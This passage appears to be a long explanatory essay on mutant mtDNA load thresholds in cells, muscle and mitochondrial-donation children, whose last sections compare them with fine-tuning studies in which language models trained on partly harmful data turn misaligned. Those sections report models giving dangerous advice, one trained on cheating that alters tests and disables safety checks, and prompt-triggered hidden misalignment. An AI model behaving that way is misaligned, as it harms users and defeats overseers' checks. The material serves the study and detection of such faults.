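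"Normal" in the table means that Hernández-Ainsa and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. They ran three independent experiments per clone for oxygen consumption, so they could easily have missed a small fall. The ATP result is firmer because they ran six experiments on the first boy's cybrids and eleven on the second's.

Some of the internal measurements would make poor warning signs. In the first boy's line, membrane voltage was low at 45% but not at 60% or 90%. Someone measuring only voltage would have picked the mildest clone as the defective one. Hydrogen peroxide, which a damaged respiratory chain is often expected to overproduce, was lowest in the clones with the highest loads.

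The cells also made more mtDNA, and the clones with the worst defects had about twice the usual number of copies. With twice the usual total, a cell with a load of 80% would have 40% of the usual number of normal copies, the same as a cell with a load of 60% and the usual total. Yet the 80% clone respired poorly and the 60% clone did not. If the copy counts are accurate, the number of normal copies alone does not explain the threshold. The extra deleted copies may be harmful, and the clones could also differ in other ways.

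### Gene expression at lower loads

Picard and colleagues (2014), in *Progressive increase in mtDNA 3243A>G heteroplasmy causes abrupt transcriptional reprogramming*, measured gene expression, or how much a cell uses each of its genes, across almost the whole range of loads. They used the same cybrids that supplied the data for the density model. Both the normal and the mutant mtDNA in these cells came from one patient. To get different loads, the group reduced the number of mtDNA copies in the cybrids, let it recover, and then grew new colonies. According to Wallace's *Transcriptomic analysis of human cybrid cell lines*, this produced stable lines with loads of about 0, 20, 30, 50, 60, 90 and 100%. The group sequenced the RNA of each line three times.

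The lines fell into four groups:

- **0%:** the normal comparison.
- **20–30%:** the cells were small, with rounded mitochondria and less messenger RNA from mtDNA.
- **50–90%:** the mitochondria were elongated, and messenger RNA from mtDNA had increased. The cells had also turned up genes for glycolysis and changed their use of many others, including genes linked to neurodegenerative disease.
- **100%:** the mitochondria were rounded again, and messenger RNA from mtDNA had fallen.

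In a statistical summary of all the genes, the lines at 20% and 30% moved progressively away from normal in one direction, while those at 50%, 60% and 90% moved in the opposite direction. A reading that falls below normal at low loads and rises above it at higher loads must equal its normal value at some load in between. A test of that reading alone, at that load, would find nothing even though the cell had changed in many other respects.

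Picard and colleagues propose that the nucleus can adopt only a limited number of states, so a gradual change in signals from the mitochondria makes it switch suddenly from one state to another. They connect these states with disease in patients, from diabetes at a mutant load of about 10–30% to brain and muscle disease at 50–90% and death around birth at 90–100%. The match is suggestive, but the experiments used bone cancer cells, which are very different from cells in the pancreas or the brain.

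The measurements were also too far apart to show whether the change was abrupt. Gene expression changed direction somewhere between 30% and 50% mutant load, but no cell line had a load between those two values, so a jump at 40% would look the same as a steady change from 30% to 50%. Each load was also a separate colony, so some of the differences might be due to the colony rather than its load.

Small increases in load also caused relatively modest defects in these cells' capacity to use oxygen. In a 2014 conference abstract, *Quantitative regulation of nuclear gene expression by mitochondrial DNA heteroplasmy*, Picard, Zhang and colleagues reported that respiration went from mildly to severely impaired as the load rose, and that the cells progressively lost parts of the respiratory chain. This decline is hard to reconcile with the threshold near 94% that Chomyn and colleagues reported in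 1992 for the same mutation and recipient cell line.

The two groups also disagree about messenger RNA from mtDNA. Picard and colleagues found less of it at 100% mutant load, whereas Chomyn and colleagues had found no significant change in cybrids with the mutation. RNA sequencing is more sensitive than the older method, which might explain why the earlier group missed the change. Differences between individual cybrid colonies might also account for the disagreement.

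*Regulation of nuclear epigenome by mitochondrial DNA heteroplasmy* (2019), a later study of cybrids with different loads of m.3243A>G, suggests how mitochondria could affect nuclear genes. Nuclear DNA is wound around proteins called histones, and chemical tags on the histones help determine which genes a cell uses. Cells make the tags from products of metabolism, so a change in the mitochondria can alter them. The paper reports that metabolism and histone tags changed in different ways at middle and high loads.

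It is still mostly unknown whether the resulting changes in gene expression protect or harm the cell, according to the review *The Mitochondrial m.3243A>G Mutation on the Dish, Lessons from In Vitro Models*. Many of the changes also seem to be specific to this mutation. 143B cells with no mtDNA cannot respire, yet they lack the changes in the expression of energy metabolism genes that are common in m.3243A>G cybrids. Gene expression is therefore a sensitive sign that something is different, but a poor measure of how much energy production a cell has lost.

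Measuring gene expression can also miss a real difference between cells. *Quantitative Variation in m.3243A > G Mutation Produce Discrete Changes in Energy Metabolism* compares cells with low and very high mutant loads. Their energy-related genes had strikingly similar expression patterns, but the cells produced energy and used fuel differently. The low-load cells had turned up the regulators that control the building of new mitochondria, while the very high-load cells had not.

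### Silent to which measurement?

In these experiments, a mutation could be silent by one measurement but not another, so geneticists' common description of a mutation as silent below its threshold needs to specify the measurement. At a load of 60%, the mutation in the Pearson cybrids had no detectable effect on oxygen consumption or ATP, but its effects were detectable in complex IV and under an electron microscope. With m.3243A>G, a load of 20% changed cell size and the shape of the mitochondria. The biochemical threshold therefore depends on which part of the respiratory chain a laboratory measures and how precisely.

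For some mutations, even respiration declines at moderate loads. *Impact of the m.13513G>A Variant on the Functions of the OXPHOS System* examines a mutation in a gene for part of complex I. Cybrids with loads of 50% and 70% had lower activity of complexes I and III and consumed less oxygen. Any threshold for this mutation must be below 50%. Two loads are too few to rule out a steady decline in respiration as the load rises from zero, with no threshold.

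This mutation may have a low threshold because it affects a protein gene rather than a tRNA gene. Cells with some mutant copies of a tRNA gene can still make proteins normally if the normal copies supply enough of the tRNA. Mutant copies of a protein gene, however, may produce faulty parts that take the place of sound ones in the finished complex. This explanation is plausible, but results from two loads of one mutation cannot prove it.

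### Limits of the design

Nearly every study measured only a few mutant loads, and the threshold often falls in a gap between them. In the first boy's Pearson cybrids, respiration began to fail somewhere between 60% and 90% mutant load. The data would fit either a sudden collapse at 75% or a slow decline across the whole interval.

Each measurement also averages over a whole culture, and a culture with a 60% load may contain some cells well above 60% and others well below. Averaging can make an abrupt threshold look gradual, so these experiments cannot show whether individual cells fail suddenly.

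Cells that cope badly tend to disappear during culture. This may bias the results, because the clones that survive to be studied may tolerate the mutation better than an average cell would. Hernández-Ainsa and colleagues could not maintain the second boy's cybrids at loads below 60%, except for those without the deletion. Their cybrids tended either to lose the deleted mtDNA or to accumulate it to more than half of the copies. They also tried three times to turn the second boy's fibroblasts, which had a load of 98%, into stem cells, but obtained only a clone without the deletion.

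Culture conditions can also hide a defect. Between experiments, the Pearson cybrids grew in a glucose-rich medium with pyruvate and uridine, which lets cells live with little respiration. The group moved them to a low-glucose medium for 72 hours before testing. A cell that seems healthy in the first medium might struggle in the second, much as a mild complex III defect in mice showed up with one fuel but not another.

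Critics most often object to the recipient nucleus, which has abnormal chromosomes and comes from a cancer cell that relies heavily on glycolysis. The review *The molecular pathology of pathogenic mitochondrial tRNA variants* favors colonies of muscle precursor cells from a single patient, some with only mutant mtDNA and some with only normal mtDNA. These colonies share the patient's own nuclear genes, and for the m.8344A>G variant they closely reproduce the molecular defects found in muscle samples. In *Impact of Mitochondrial A3243G Heteroplasmy on Mitochondrial Bioenergetics and Dynamics*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2022) used cells more like those of the affected organ, turning patients' fibroblasts into nerve cells with mutant loads of 20%, 68% and over 95%.

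The choice of cell can change the result. *Constitutive activation of the PI3K-Akt-mTORC1 pathway sustains the m.3243 A > G mtDNA mutation* reports a large fall in oxygen consumption in fibroblasts from two patients, with mutant loads of 86% and 30%. Both loads are below the threshold that Chomyn and colleagues found in cybrids. But the healthy comparison fibroblasts came from other people, so nuclear genes might account for some of the difference. Cybrids are meant to solve this problem.

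### Lowering the load

A stronger test would be to change the load within one cell line and check whether function returns. Mitochondrial gene editing makes this possible. An enzyme enters the mitochondria and cuts only the mutant copies of the DNA, the cell destroys the cut copies, and the remaining ones multiply to replace them. In 2018 Gammage and colleagues used this method in mice with a mutation in a tRNA gene. The load in their hearts fell and the molecular and biochemical signs of the defect receded, so the damage was at least partly reversible.

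Hernández-Ainsa and colleagues predict that raising normal copies to 40% would restore mitochondrial function in tissues affected by Pearson syndrome. They infer this from comparing clones with different loads, and did not lower the load in any one clone. There is a little support in the first boy's blood, where the load stayed at 85% until he was 30 months old and then fell to 60% over the following years, as he stopped needing transfusions. His blood-forming cells may have recovered because their load fell, or healthier cells with lower loads may have replaced the others.

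Function could also return at a different mutant load from the one at which it was lost. In the 2019 study of histone tags, restoring mitochondrial function reversed the changes in the tags, so those changes at least are not permanent. But if gene expression stayed altered after editing had lowered a cell's load from 60% to 30%, the cell's condition would depend on its past load as well as its current one. The threshold would then be lower when measured as the load falls than when measured as it rises. To test this, researchers would have to lower the load of one cell line in small steps and measure complex IV, respiration and gene expression at each step.

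## Observations in patients and their tissues

Researchers can cut a single fibre out of a muscle biopsy and measure its mutant load, which is not possible with a whole culture of cybrids. This lets them test Burr and Chinnery's explanation of the mosaic in patients' muscle, which is that the deficient fibres are those above the biochemical threshold and that weakness depends on how many there are. For one mutation, there is now good evidence that deficient fibres have high loads, but the link between their number and a patient's weakness is less certain.

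### Single muscle fibres

Ahmed, Taylor and colleagues, in *Quantifying phenotype and genotype distributions in single muscle fibres from patients* (2022), studied biopsies from 17 adults with m.3243A>G. They stained thin slices for one protein from complex I, one from complex IV, and porin, which indicates how much mitochondrial material a fibre contains. A clustering algorithm then sorted each patient's fibres by these readings and found two groups in 15 patients. The researchers called the group closer to healthy muscle "normal" and the other "deficient". The deficient share ranged from 3.6% to 64.3%.

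In ten of the patients, the load was also measured in about 100 separate fibres each. Loads within one biopsy often ranged from near 0 to near 100%, so the muscle's average described its individual fibres poorly. Six muscles had widely spread loads, and between 8% and 61% of their fibres were deficient. In the other four, the fibres' loads were close to the muscle's average. Two of these had few deficient fibres (3.6% and 6.9%), and in the other two the algorithm could not separate a deficient group. This agrees with the earlier calculation that, at the same average load, a wider spread puts more cells past a threshold.

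Ahmed and colleagues plotted the loads of normal and deficient fibres as two curves and took the load where the curves crossed as their estimate of the threshold. Only six patients had enough deficient fibres for this method. The median estimate was 82.9%, with a 50% interval from 81.5% to 84.1%. No two patients differed significantly, but six patients are too few to rule out modest differences.

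Ahmed and colleagues' estimate is lower than the threshold of about 94% in cybrids with the same mutation. Part of the gap may arise because they measured amounts of protein. If each later stage absorbs some of the loss, protein should fall at a lower mutant load than respiration does.

The two groups of fibres could appear whether fibres fail abruptly or lose function smoothly as mutant load rises. The deficient fibres had loads clustered at the high end. If mutant copies tend to take over a fibre once they are common, few fibres will have loads near the threshold at any one time, and even a smooth decline will produce two groups. Distinguishing abrupt failure from smooth decline would require many fibres with loads close to the threshold.

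In most of these patients, more fibres lacked complex I than complex IV, so the usual stain for complex IV would have missed much of the damage. Earlier researchers who stained only for complex IV had found few deficient fibres in people with this mutation, and none in some patients.

The share of deficient fibres had no significant association with muscle disease (p = 0.155) or with the patients' overall disease score (p = 0.548). This is weak evidence against a link, because there were only 17 patients and a biopsy samples one spot in one muscle. The choice of patients also biases the results. Older patients had fewer deficient fibres, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute to doctors mostly taking biopsies from younger carriers who are more seriously ill.

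### Seventy-six publications on protein genes

The mutation m.3243A>G affects a tRNA gene. For mutations in protein-coding genes, the broadest collection of evidence is in *A systematic review on the biochemical threshold of mitochondrial genetic variants* (Fetterman, 2024). The review covers 76 papers, published between 1991 and 2023, that measured both the mutant load and the activity of the affected complex in human tissue or cells. These papers describe 68 different mutations and contain 69 cases for complex I, 12 for complex III (13 in the review's main text), 16 for complex IV and 49 for complex V. The review compares the cases by residual activity, the percentage of a complex's normal activity that remains.

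Two mutations had enough cases for a statistical test, Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of patients. τ is −1 if the patient with the higher load always has the lower activity, +1 if that patient always has the higher activity, and about 0 if there is no pattern. Either a threshold or a steady decline should therefore give a negative value.

For m.13513G>A, in a complex I gene, load did not correlate with activity in muscle (τ = 0.21, P = 0.4, n = 10). For m.8993T>G, in a complex V gene, higher loads went with lower activity in 13 muscle samples (τ = −0.58, P = 0.01), but Fetterman cautions that this result probably depends on a single case. Nine fibroblast samples showed no such correlation (τ = −0.11, P = 0.7). The two null results are also weak. With ten patients, τ must be beyond about ±0.5 to reach significance, so the test could easily miss a moderate correlation.

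The individual cases vary more than a general threshold would allow:

| Mutation and complex | Tissue | Mutant load | Residual activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| m.10158T>C, complex I | Fibroblasts, one patient | 30% | 98% |
| m.10158T>C, complex I | Muscle, four patients | 83–85% | 15–27% |
| m.13045A>G, complex I | Muscle, two patients | 50%; 84% | Normal; 36% |
| m.14487T>C, complex I | Muscle, four patients | 50%; 80%; 84%; 95% | 28%; 60%; 21%; 15% |
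| m.15800C>T, complex III | Muscle, one patient | 45% | 27% |
| m.9789T>C, complex IV | Muscle, one patient | 50% | 10% |
| m.9396G>A, complex IV | Muscle, one patient | 94% | 78% |
| m.15635T>C, complex III | Muscle; liver; fibroblasts, one patient | 100% in each | 83%; 66%; 7% |

The results for m.10158T>C and m.13045A>G fit the conventional threshold. Those for m.15800C>T and m.9789T>C suggest a threshold below 50%, and m.9396G>A did little harm at a load of 94%. The patient with m.15635T>C had the mutation in every copy in all three tissues, so differences in load cannot explain why the fibroblasts had lost almost all their complex III activity while the muscle had lost very little.

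One patient with m.13513G>A had only 8% residual activity in muscle at a load of 26%. A low threshold alone would not account for this, because if mutant copies contributed nothing, 74% of the normal supply would remain and activity should be at least roughly that high. Mutant proteins may interfere with normal ones, as the low activity of cybrids with the same mutation at 50% load also suggests. tRNA mutations may interfere too. *The molecular pathology of pathogenic mitochondrial tRNA variants* reports that high loads of m.3243A>G in muscle fibres stop additional normal copies from rescuing the respiratory chain.

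The low activity could also have another cause. One of two siblings with m.3697G>A, another complex I mutation, had a load above 97% in muscle and 8% residual activity. The other had a load below 1% but only 16% residual activity. Such a low load is unlikely to explain so large a loss, so something else was probably wrong in that muscle or in the measurement. The same could be true of any single case with a low load.

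Differences between laboratories explain only some of the variation. One group measured muscle from three patients who each had more than 90% m.13513G>A and found residual activity ranging from 12% to 47%. Fetterman suspects that other genes change how well a person tolerates the mutation.

### Why so few studies can locate a threshold

Locating a threshold requires measurements on both sides of it, for the same mutation in the same tissue, and these are rare in the literature. For example, each of the 16 complex IV cases involves a different mutation, so there is only one data point per mutation. Most of the mutations in the review appear in only a few people, usually at loads above 60%.

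Published cases include few low mutant loads because doctors take muscle from people who are ill, and ill people tend to have high loads. Healthy relatives with loads of 20% or 40% could fill in the lower part of the curve, but they have little reason to undergo a biopsy. Researchers also rarely obtain heart or brain tissue, although these organs are often the worst affected.

Selection can also make a threshold look too low. The ten muscles with m.13513G>A had loads between 14% and 90%, and none had more than 54% residual activity. A carrier with a load of 14% and a healthy muscle would probably never have become a case report, so the deficiency in all ten muscles doesn't establish that the threshold is below 14%. The cases are good evidence that severe deficiency can occur at low loads, but they don't reliably show how often it does.

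According to Fetterman, the frequently cited range of 60–80% usually comes from a different kind of evidence, cybrid studies, most of them on tRNA mutations. Cells make more tRNA than they need, and normal tRNA may last longer than the mutant form, which would raise the threshold for these mutations.

### What a blood sample can miss

Even an accurate measurement can mislead if it comes from the wrong tissue. Grady, Pickett and colleagues (2018), in *mtDNA heteroplasmy level and copy number indicate disease burden*, compared blood, urine and muscle from 242 adult carriers of m.3243A>G, though they had muscle from only 77. They put the fall in blood with age at about 2.3% of the load each year and offer a correction:

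age-adjusted load = blood load / 0.977^(age + 12)

After correction for the decline in blood load with age, a measured load of 15% becomes 32% in a 20-year-old and 63% in a 50-year-old. The corrected values match muscle load on average but account for only about half of its variation, so they are a rough guide for any one person. The decline is also not universal, since blood load was stable or rising in 14 of 35 people followed for at least four years.

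Four carriers, all over 48, had the mutation in their urine but not at detectable levels in their blood. The load in blood probably declines because blood stem cells with high loads gradually lose out to healthier ones. If so, the easiest tissue to test is also one that eliminates the mutation being tested for. Chinnery notes that some large deletions cannot be detected in blood at all.

Mutant loads measured in urine were about 19 percentage points higher in men than in women. Repeated samples from the same person often gave different results, varying by 20–33% in several people and by 55% in one. The mix of cells in urine changes with sex, age, infection and time of day, which may explain much of this variation.

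A muscle biopsy can mislead too, if the needle happens to hit a patch of fibres with low loads.

### How much of the severity load explains

Grady and colleagues also asked how well load predicts disease severity. They used a clinical scale in which doctors rate symptoms across the body from 0 to 5. Blood load and age together explained 27% of the variation in the total score. In the smaller group with muscle samples, muscle load predicted severity no better than blood or urine load.

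Muscle load and age explained 21% of the variation, and adding the number of mtDNA copies raised this to 40%. Patients with more copies had milder disease, which would make sense if the absolute number of normal copies matters. However, it is unclear which causes which, because very ill people move less, and inactivity may reduce the number of copies in muscle.

That leaves at least 60% of the variation unexplained. Some of it must come from measuring the wrong tissue, since nobody can routinely sample the brain of a patient with stroke-like episodes. Nuclear genes and environment probably matter too. A weak correlation does not rule out a sharp threshold in each cell, because a person's score combines many organs with different loads and different thresholds. Scores rose with load on average, but the scores of people at low and high loads overlapped widely, so a doctor cannot infer a patient's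 prognosis from the load.

### Carriers who are not patients

Studies of the general population avoid some of the bias in hospital cases. *Nuclear genetic control of mtDNA copy number and heteroplasmy in humans* used UK Biobank, a large collection of health and genetic data from British volunteers. About 1 in 192 people carried at least one of ten well-known harmful mtDNA mutations. Carriers of m.3243A>G had higher long-term blood sugar and blood fats on average, and worse hearing and vision. The other mutations tested had no such associations.

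*Mitochondrial DNA m.3243A > G heteroplasmy affects multiple aging phenotypes* reports a similar pattern in older people without diagnosed mitochondrial disease. Their mutant loads in blood ranged from 0 to 19%. Those with higher loads had weaker muscles, poorer cognition and higher mortality, and the impairment was clearest in the top third.

Blood loads in old age are a poor guide to loads in other tissues, so these results don't necessarily contradict a threshold above 80%. Grady and colleagues' formula converts a blood load of 5% at age 75 to an age-adjusted load of 38%. The formula cannot hold for everyone, because it would convert a load of 19% at that age to more than 100%. Some of these people may have had muscle or brain cells well past the threshold.

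Another possible explanation is that moderate loads do some harm. In cybrids, gene expression and cell size changed at loads of 20–30%, far below the level at which respiration collapsed. Blood samples cannot separate the two explanations, but they do establish that people who count as unaffected in a clinic can differ measurably, as a group, from people without the mutation. Researchers need hundreds or thousands of participants to detect such small differences, which an ordinary examination of one person would miss.

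### The threshold in clinical use

Doctors have to choose a safe load when they help a carrier have children. In preimplantation genetic testing, a laboratory measures the load in a cell from each embryo, and the clinic uses embryos with low loads. Women whose eggs nearly all have high loads can instead use mitochondrial donation. In the British version, embryologists fertilize the mother's egg and a donor's egg, then replace the nuclear DNA in the donor's egg with the nuclear DNA from the mother's. A little of the mother's mtDNA comes with it, which embryologists call carry-over.

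Two papers in 2025 described the first eight children born after mitochondrial donation in Newcastle. *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, 2025) reports that five had no detectable mutation in blood by the standard test, which can miss loads of up to about 3%. More sensitive sequencing of samples from three of those five found loads between 0.06% and 0.17%. The other three children had loads of 5%, 12% and 16% in blood. *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reports loads of 9%, 13% and 20% in urine from the same three children.

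McFarland and colleagues judged all eight to be below the threshold for clinical disease. How wide the margin is depends on which threshold one uses:

- **80%:** Progress Educational Trust's *Healthy children born after mitochondrial donation in the UK*, a charity's account for the public, gives this as the level that symptoms usually require.
- **60%:** Hyslop and colleagues associate loads above this with an increased risk of symptoms.
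- **30%:** the Newcastle clinic prefers embryos below this level in preimplantation testing, though it also considers the mutation and the family's history.
- **18%:** *Genetic testing for mitochondrial disease*, a set of British guidelines, mentions this as a proposed limit for embryos and advises judging each case separately. *De novo mtDNA point mutations are common* says that loads below about 18% are not expected to cause symptoms in more than 95% of cases.

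The two higher figures are loads at which illness becomes likely, and the two lower ones are safety limits. The child with 16% in his blood is far below both higher figures but only just below the strictest limit, and his urine reading of 20% is slightly above that limit. The urine reading is no reason to expect illness, since the limit applies to embryos and urine readings are noisy. But his margin is much narrower than a comparison with 80% suggests.

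The evidence behind the safety limits is uncertain. Hyslop and colleagues cite *PGD and heteroplasmic mitochondrial DNA point mutations*, in which Hellebrekers, Wolfe and colleagues (2012) drew on data from patients with many different mutations and warned that their conclusions rested partly on estimates and were not absolutely certain. For m.3243A>G, doctors in *Segregation of mtDNA Throughout Human Embryofetal Development* assumed that a fetal load above 60% might predict serious disease and that one below 30% would "hopefully" mean mild disease or none. They had no data on how a load between 30% and 60% before birth would affect a child.

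Testing one cell of an embryo adds sampling error. Sallevelt, Dreesen and colleagues (2013), in *Preimplantation genetic diagnosis in mitochondrial DNA disorders*, found that cells from the same embryo differed in mutant load by less than 10 percentage points in about 80% of embryos, but by more than 15 in about 11%. *Three-parent babies* describes a case in which a clinic transferred an embryo with a measured load of 12%. The boy had a load of 47% in blood at six weeks and 46% at 18 months.

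Loads can also rise after mitochondrial donation. In an earlier trial of a related technique for infertility, 40–60% of one baby's mtDNA, out of six babies born, came from the mother. Hyslop and colleagues do not think unusually large carry-over explains the loads of 12% and 16% in Newcastle. Embryos with similar carry-over, which the clinic could not use for treatment, had loads of at most 2.8%. The mother's mtDNA may have replicated faster than the donor's, or been unevenly distributed among the embryo's cells.

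The clinicians could sample only blood and urine, and McFarland and colleagues say they do not know whether these fully represent other tissues. The mother of the boy with 16% had 36% in blood but 94% in muscle. This gap should be smaller in a newborn, whose blood load has not had decades to fall. Follow-up measurements will matter more than the first reading. In the child who had 5% in blood at birth, the mutation was undetectable in blood at 18 months.

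All eight children were healthy at birth and have developed normally so far. One had brief seizures that stopped without treatment, and another had an abnormal heart rhythm that responded to medication. The child with seizures had no detectable maternal mtDNA, and the heart problem is not a known effect of the mutation in that family. Good health in early childhood is limited evidence about the threshold, because five of the eight were at risk of Leber's hereditary optic neuropathy, which usually begins in adulthood and spares many carriers. Hyslop and colleagues therefore call mitochondrial donation a way of reducing risk.

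### How much of the textbook threshold survives

Turnbull, Lax and colleagues (2010) give the textbook view in *The mitochondrial brain* that symptoms typically require 70–90% mutant mtDNA, with marked differences between mutations. A biochemical threshold in that range is well supported for m.3243A>G in muscle fibres. Thresholds in cultured cells are similar or higher for this mutation and m.8344A>G. There is no comparable figure for mutations in protein-coding genes, and researchers would probably find thresholds below 60% for several of these mutations if they could measure enough carriers.

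The 60–90% range is least reliable for predicting when a person becomes ill. Some people have symptoms at low measured loads, while others have only mild symptoms at high loads. Even clinics that accept the textbook figure choose embryos with loads far below it. A general rule that living systems tolerate 60–90% defective parts would therefore be a poor starting point for predictions about AI. The narrower finding in muscle is a better model, where researchers measured the share of defective copies and the resulting damage in the same cell.

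## Fine-tuning experiments that vary the share of harmful data

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers all contained security flaws. Afterwards the model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This was the first report of emergent misalignment, and other kinds of bad training data produce it too. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a GPT-4o model trained on wrong car maintenance advice. When a user needed money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

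All the training examples in these cases were bad. To test smaller shares, researchers replace some of the bad examples with good ones and keep the total fixed. They fine-tune a separate model for each share, ask every model the same questions, most of them on topics outside the training data, and count the harmful answers. The fixed total keeps the amount of training equal, but it also ties the number of bad examples to their share (5% of 6,000 is 300, and 25% is 1,500), so researchers cannot tell from such a series whether the number or the share matters.

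### The mixtures at OpenAI

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, measured both the behaviour and the internals of models trained on different shares of harmful data. A test for hidden defects requires both measurements. They trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, mixing secure with insecure code, or correct health advice with subtly wrong advice that sounds sensible. For example, one wrong answer advises a user who gets nosebleeds after using a sauna to take a low dose of aspirin beforehand, although aspirin thins the blood.

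Each model then answered 44 open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harmful intent, and only grades of 4 and 5 counted as misaligned. Misaligned answers first appeared at a 25% share of harmful data in the health-advice series and at 75% in the code series, where the effect was still mild. At a 5% share, the misalignment score was still 0% in both series, but an internal feature that the group calls the "toxic persona" was already substantially more active.

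The choice of questions may explain part of the gap between 25% and 75%. Ten of the 44 questions concern health, so a model trained on bad health advice had more chances to repeat what it had learned than one trained on bad code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses a stricter definition of emergent misalignment that excludes such repetition. When Wang and colleagues used a broader set of 179 questions on the code mixtures, security flaws in the models' code rose above the baseline before any other fault did.

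The grading rule could also produce a flat stretch by itself. Suppose that harmfulness is normally distributed across a model's answers, and that the cutoff for "misaligned" is 3 standard deviations above a clean model's average. Suppose also that the average rises linearly with the contamination share, by 2 standard deviations in total. The percentage of answers above the cutoff is then 0.1% for a clean model, 0.2% at a share of 5%, 0.6% at 25%, 2.3% at 50%, 6.7% at 75% and 16% at 100%. With a few hundred answers per model, most people would place a threshold around 50%, even though average harmfulness rises steadily across the whole range.

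### How OpenAI found the feature

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, before the harmful fine-tuning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a dictionary. This dictionary had 2.1 million features, of which at most 64 were active for any one piece of text.

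The search for relevant features then had three steps:

1. They ran the 44 test questions through GPT-4o and through nine versions of it that had trained on bad data, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most.
2. They added each feature artificially to the original model's internal numbers to find out whether its answers became harmful. They also subtracted the most promising ones from misaligned models, to find out whether the answers improved.
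3. They looked up the texts that activate the ten most effective features. The toxic persona, which had the strongest effect, responds mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters.

The intervention in step 2 is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour. Adding the feature to the original model also made it better at predicting the wrong answers in the training sets. Training rewards better predictions, so it is plausible that every bad example strengthens the feature a little, even when there are few of them.

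But step 1 needed models that were already misaligned, and questions that brought the misalignment out. A doctor who compares severely ill patients with healthy people can find a blood marker, and may later find it slightly raised in people without symptoms. The marker is useful for a known disease, but this does not show that anyone could have found it before the first patient fell ill. The 5% mixtures were not among the nine models used in the selection, so the early rise was a fair test of the feature, but it did not test whether an auditor who did not know what to look for would have picked that feature out of 2.1 million.

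Wang and colleagues tried to relax this condition by repeating the ranking with examples from the fine-tuning data instead of the test questions. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th, and three features related to sarcasm ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. An auditor could read through a list of that length, but the ranking still came from nine models trained only on bad data. The group did not attempt the causal step without test questions.

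An experiment with a different kind of training suggests that a raised feature can indicate a fault even when the score is zero. The group fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating in programming tasks, such as altering the tests that check the code. This model scored 0% on the 44 questions, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. In further tests, it was more likely to disable safety checks and to state answers it had no means of knowing, faults that the 44 questions had not covered.

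The mismatch also appeared as misalignment decreased. When the group retrained an insecure-code model on correct health advice, the model's misalignment score fell to 0.5% within 35 training steps, but the toxic persona feature only became less active and did not return to its baseline.

### Questions that resemble the training data

Whether a model fine-tuned on a low share of harmful data behaves differently depends heavily on the question it is asked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On eight standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time at every share of insecure code up to 90%. For GPT-4.1 the limit was 2.1%. Each rate is based on 2,400 answers, 100 per question from each of three models, so a small sample cannot explain why the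 rates stayed low across so wide a range.

They then asked the same questions but added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts look like the coding data.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, misaligned answers | GPT-4.1, misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Misalignment appeared even when only 5% of the data was harmful. The curve for GPT-4o is nearly the opposite of a threshold, because most of the harm appears by 20% and raising the share from there to 90% adds little.

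A likely reason is that the overall share of 20% is misleading here. Every coding example in these mixtures was insecure and every conversation was benign, so the harmful share among coding examples was always 100%. The model could learn to behave badly when coding and well in conversation. In OpenAI's mixtures, good and bad answers responded to the same kind of request, so the model had less to distinguish them by. A muscle's average mutant load can be misleading in the same way.

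Dubiński and colleagues found the same split with recipes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Misalignment also varied less regularly on individual questions than on average. With insecure code, it began abruptly above a certain share on some questions, while on others it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. To check this, the group trained six models instead of three at shares of 20%, 50% and 90%, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. An average over eight questions can therefore rise smoothly even when misalignment on some of them jumps, much as a tissue average can hide cells that fail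 suddenly.

### Internal signals in small models

Two experiments on much smaller models also found an internal change before a behavioural one. In an exploratory experiment, researchers trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. They measured how far each model's activity at one layer was from that of a model trained only on good advice. With 5% bad advice, this distance was already 28% of its value with 100% bad advice, and with 10% it was 45%. Other language models, acting as judges, flagged a meaningful number of answers only at 100%.

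Some of the 28% may be noise. Two models trained on good advice will still differ a little, for instance because they saw the examples in a different order. A distance is never negative, so these random differences add to it instead of cancelling out. The experiment used a single good-advice model as its reference, so the size of this noise is unknown. A straight line through the values at 5% and 10% reaches 11% with no harmful data, so noise could account for a good part of the first reading. Noise probably doesn't account for all of it, because the distance kept growing with the share of harmful data. The distance also doesn't show whether the models had moved towards harmful behaviour or merely away from the reference.

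In the behavioural half of the experiment, an AI agent rewrote the test prompts over many rounds. The improved prompts drew flagged answers from models trained on 50% harmful data, whereas the original prompts had done so only at 100%. The models had not changed, so the original threshold must have come from the test.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) used proper controls for noise. Its method runs the original model and its fine-tuned version on the same 10 to 30 prompts and subtracts one set of internal numbers from the other. A sparse autoencoder then removes features that reflect only writing style, and the size of what remains is the score. In a model with half a billion weights, the score separated contaminated from clean versions almost perfectly at every share of harmful data from 1% to 20%. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random text produced no signal, so the method does not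 simply detect any fine-tuning. The score was less reliable for another model, SmolLM2, where a version contaminated at a 5% share outscored a clean one only about 82% of the time.

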